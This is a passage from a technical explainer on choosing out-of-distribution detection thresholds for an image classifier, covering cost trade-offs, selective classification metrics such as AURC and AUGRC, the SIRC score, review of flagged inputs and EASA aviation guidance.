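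All four rows describe one detector with one AUROC, so the operator can't use the AUROC to choose a threshold. The choice depends on the loss from each kind of error. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, perhaps a minute of someone's time. The next table gives the total loss from false alarms and missed OOD inputs.

| Cost of one missed OOD input | No detector | Reject 0.1% | Reject 1% | Reject 5% | Reject 20% |
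|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **10,000** | 10,549 | 18,240 | 55,950 | 202,710 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 96,499 | **92,490** | 109,950 | 228,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 955,999 | 834,990 | 649,950 | **490,800** |

If a miss is only ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the operator would do better with no detector than with any of these thresholds. If it is a thousand times as harmful, rejecting a fifth of ordinary inputs is the least harmful option shown. Rejecting 5% of them is never the least harmful. Researchers use 5% by convention to compare detectors in papers, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a particular application.

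### Counting the classifier's own errors

The calculation so far is too pessimistic because it treats every rejected ID input as a loss, even if the classifier would have mislabelled it. If the classifier would have mislabelled 25,000 of the 49,950 rejected ID inputs, about half of all alarms would have prevented a wrong label, although fewer than 1% involve an OOD input.

In this broader task, called selective classification, a system may decline to answer to avoid wrong answers of any kind. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers the risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and an operator can use it to find, for example, the highest coverage that keeps the risk below 2%.

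Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, called AURC, where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. They propose replacing selective risk with generalized risk:

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

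generalized risk = wrong answers given / all inputs

The area under the new curve is called AUGRC. To show the difference with an invented example, suppose two scores each rank the same ten predictions from most to least confident, and two of the predictions are wrong. AUROC here measures how well each score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and each area is an average over the ten possible coverages.

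| Score | Ranks of the wrong predictions | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

With score A, the most confident prediction is wrong, so selective risk is 100% when the system answers one input, 50% when it answers two, and so on. That one mistake doubles the AURC. Generalized risk at those coverages is only 10%, because one input in ten has received a wrong answer.

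The same thing happened with real data. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, and the one with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC. A handful of the other method's 446 mistakes were very confident, and these were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC has a simple formula, in which a is the classifier's accuracy:

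AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 85% has an AUGRC of 0.0185. Raising the AUROC to 95% would lower the AUGRC to 0.0095, and raising the accuracy to 95% instead would lower it to 0.0084. Improving the classifier can therefore prevent as many wrong answers as improving the score.

AUGRC averages over all thresholds, so it is useful for comparing candidates. Once the operator has chosen a threshold, selective risk at that threshold is the better figure to report, because it is the chance that an answer shown to the user is wrong.

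### Better OOD detection, worse error detection

When OOD inputs are mixed in, a selective classifier should accept correct ID predictions and reject both incorrect ID predictions and OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis measured both kinds of rejection on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The OOD results are averages over ten image sets.

| Score | AUROC, correct predictions against errors | AUROC, correct predictions against OOD |
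|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.7% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.6% | 90.2% |
| SIRC, from MSP and nearest neighbours | 90.4% | 93.0% |

Jaeger and colleagues objected that ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) tests reward a detector for accepting in-distribution (ID) images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues found this with the maximum logit, which ranked images from new classes almost exactly as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) did but ranked misclassified ID images higher. Replacing the MSP with energy improved detection of OOD images by 1.2 points but worsened detection of the classifier's errors by more than 8.

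SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) keeps the MSP as the main score and adds a second one that matters only when it is unusually low. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the second score lies above its ID average. With the settings that Xia and Bouganis recommend, the combined score is

−(1 − MSP) × (1 + e^−(z + 3))

For a typical ID input, z is about 0 and the last factor is 1.05, so the ranking is almost the same as the MSP's. The factor is 2 when z is −3 and about 21 when z is −6. The pizza and the selfie both had a confidence of 0.826, but if the selfie's features were far from those of any training image, with z at −6, its factor would be about 21.

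| Input | MSP | z | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.826 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Selfie | 0.826 | −6 | −3.67 |
| Another selfie | 0.999 | −6 | −0.02 |

SIRC separates the first selfie from the pizza, which the MSP could not do. It still accepts the second selfie more readily than the pizza, because that selfie's MSP is so close to 1 that multiplying the gap by 21 makes little difference. SIRC also didn't help with new classes that closely resemble known ones. On the set of such classes, its AUROC was 85.6%, the same as the MSP's.

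The value of the extra score depends on how common OOD inputs are and how much harm mislabeling them does. In the example with a million inputs, if the classifier mislabels 10% of ID inputs and the threshold stops 25,000 of these errors, about 74,900 wrong labels on known classes still reach users, along with 600 labels on OOD inputs. An OOD mistake would have to be about 125 times as harmful as an ordinary one for the two groups to do equal harm in total. Xia and Bouganis varied the mix of inputs and the weight given to each kind of error. They found that the plain MSP was best when ordinary errors dominated, but SIRC overtook it as OOD inputs became more important.

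### What to do with a flagged input

Withholding the label is the simplest response. Showing a message such as "try another photo" takes the operator almost no effort and works well for blur or bad light, but a user whose dish isn't one of the classifier's classes will only get the same message again. After a second alarm, the app could ask the user to type the name of the dish, which also gives the operator a label for the photo.

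Sending flagged inputs to people works only if there are enough reviewers. At one minute each, the 50,350 alarms would take about 840 hours, and a reviewer would see more than a hundred known dishes for every new one. Quick automatic checks, such as testing for a blank image or asking for a second photograph, should therefore come first. If staff can review only 5,000 cases, the operator can send them the 5,000 with the lowest scores and withhold the label on the rest.

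Another option is a fallback, such as a broader label, a slower but more accurate model or, in a vehicle, a safe stop. The operator has to test the fallback on flagged inputs, because its accuracy on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how well it handles flagged ones.

The operator can also label some flagged inputs and add them to the next training set. These examples will be biased towards inputs for which the old network gave unusual outputs. If the detector catches only 40% of the photographs of a new dish, the other 60% may look quite different from the flagged ones, and they will be missing from the new training set.

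For each alarm, the log should record:

- the input, or a reference to it if privacy rules forbid keeping a copy
- the time, the device and the version of the classifier
- the score, the threshold and the top-k list
- the response, and what a person or the user later found the input to be

The detector's misses never appear in a log of alarms, so the operator must also check some accepted inputs. In the example, only about one accepted input in 1,600 is OOD, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain at most one. Sampling more heavily just above the threshold helps because, under the bell-curve assumption, about one in 350 inputs between the 5% and 10% thresholds is OOD. If the log records each input's chance of selection, the operator can correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total number of misses. Confident mistakes lie far above the threshold, so part of the sample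 should always come from there.

Researchers have studied this division of labour more closely in medicine than in most fields. Traub and colleagues cite three studies of breast-cancer screening in which AI takes over part of the reading or sorting of mammograms. Judging by their titles, all three are retrospective analyses or simulations. Such studies can estimate how many cases a threshold would send to a radiologist, but not how radiologists behave when most of the cases sent to them as doubtful turn out to be ordinary.

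### Official guidance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed some of the most detailed official guidance on this subject. Its concept paper on machine learning, which EASA describes as a basis for future rules, includes a section on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component is meant to work, such as a range of altitudes, light levels and types of runway. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report that EASA wrote with the company Daedalean, treats OOD inputs as part of the safety assessment and discusses in-flight monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft by camera.

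Checking the operating domain and detecting OOD inputs complement each other. An altimeter can show that an aircraft is outside its permitted altitude range even if the OOD detector doesn't flag the camera image. An image can also be OOD when every listed condition is met, for example if it shows a hot-air balloon and the conditions don't cover balloons. A food app could similarly check image size, brightness and file type before it computes any score.

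In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness and opened it to three months of public comment. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as guidance for industry on meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act, with a second proposal planned for 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for the machine-learning component. Developers still have to work out many of the details themselves, including choosing a threshold and justifying it with tests.

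### When to set the threshold again

Retraining calls for a new threshold, and so can a new camera, a different way of resizing images or lower numerical precision, because these can also alter the scores of ID inputs. Adding a label changes the task as well as the scores, because a dish that was OOD becomes ID and its images have to move to the ID test set.

The best threshold can also change while the scores stay the same. If a new restaurant chain makes unlisted dishes ten times as common, or the reviewing team shrinks by half, the trade-off between missing unlisted dishes and raising false alarms changes, and the operator should recalculate the threshold.

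A rise in the share of flagged inputs, say from 5% to 7%, is a reason to investigate before changing anything. It could mean that more new dishes are arriving, in which case the detector is working as intended, or that known dishes now look different. A person can usually tell which by checking a few hundred of the flagged photographs.

The operator should set the new threshold from recent inputs that a person has confirmed to be in-distribution, then rerun the OOD tests to see which OOD inputs the detector misses. If the threshold instead moves automatically so that it always flags 5% of recent inputs, the detector will miss a larger share of OOD inputs as they become more common, because they take up much of the 5%. For example, if 10% of recent inputs are OOD, the detector would catch only 28% of them instead of 40%, under the bell-curve assumption.
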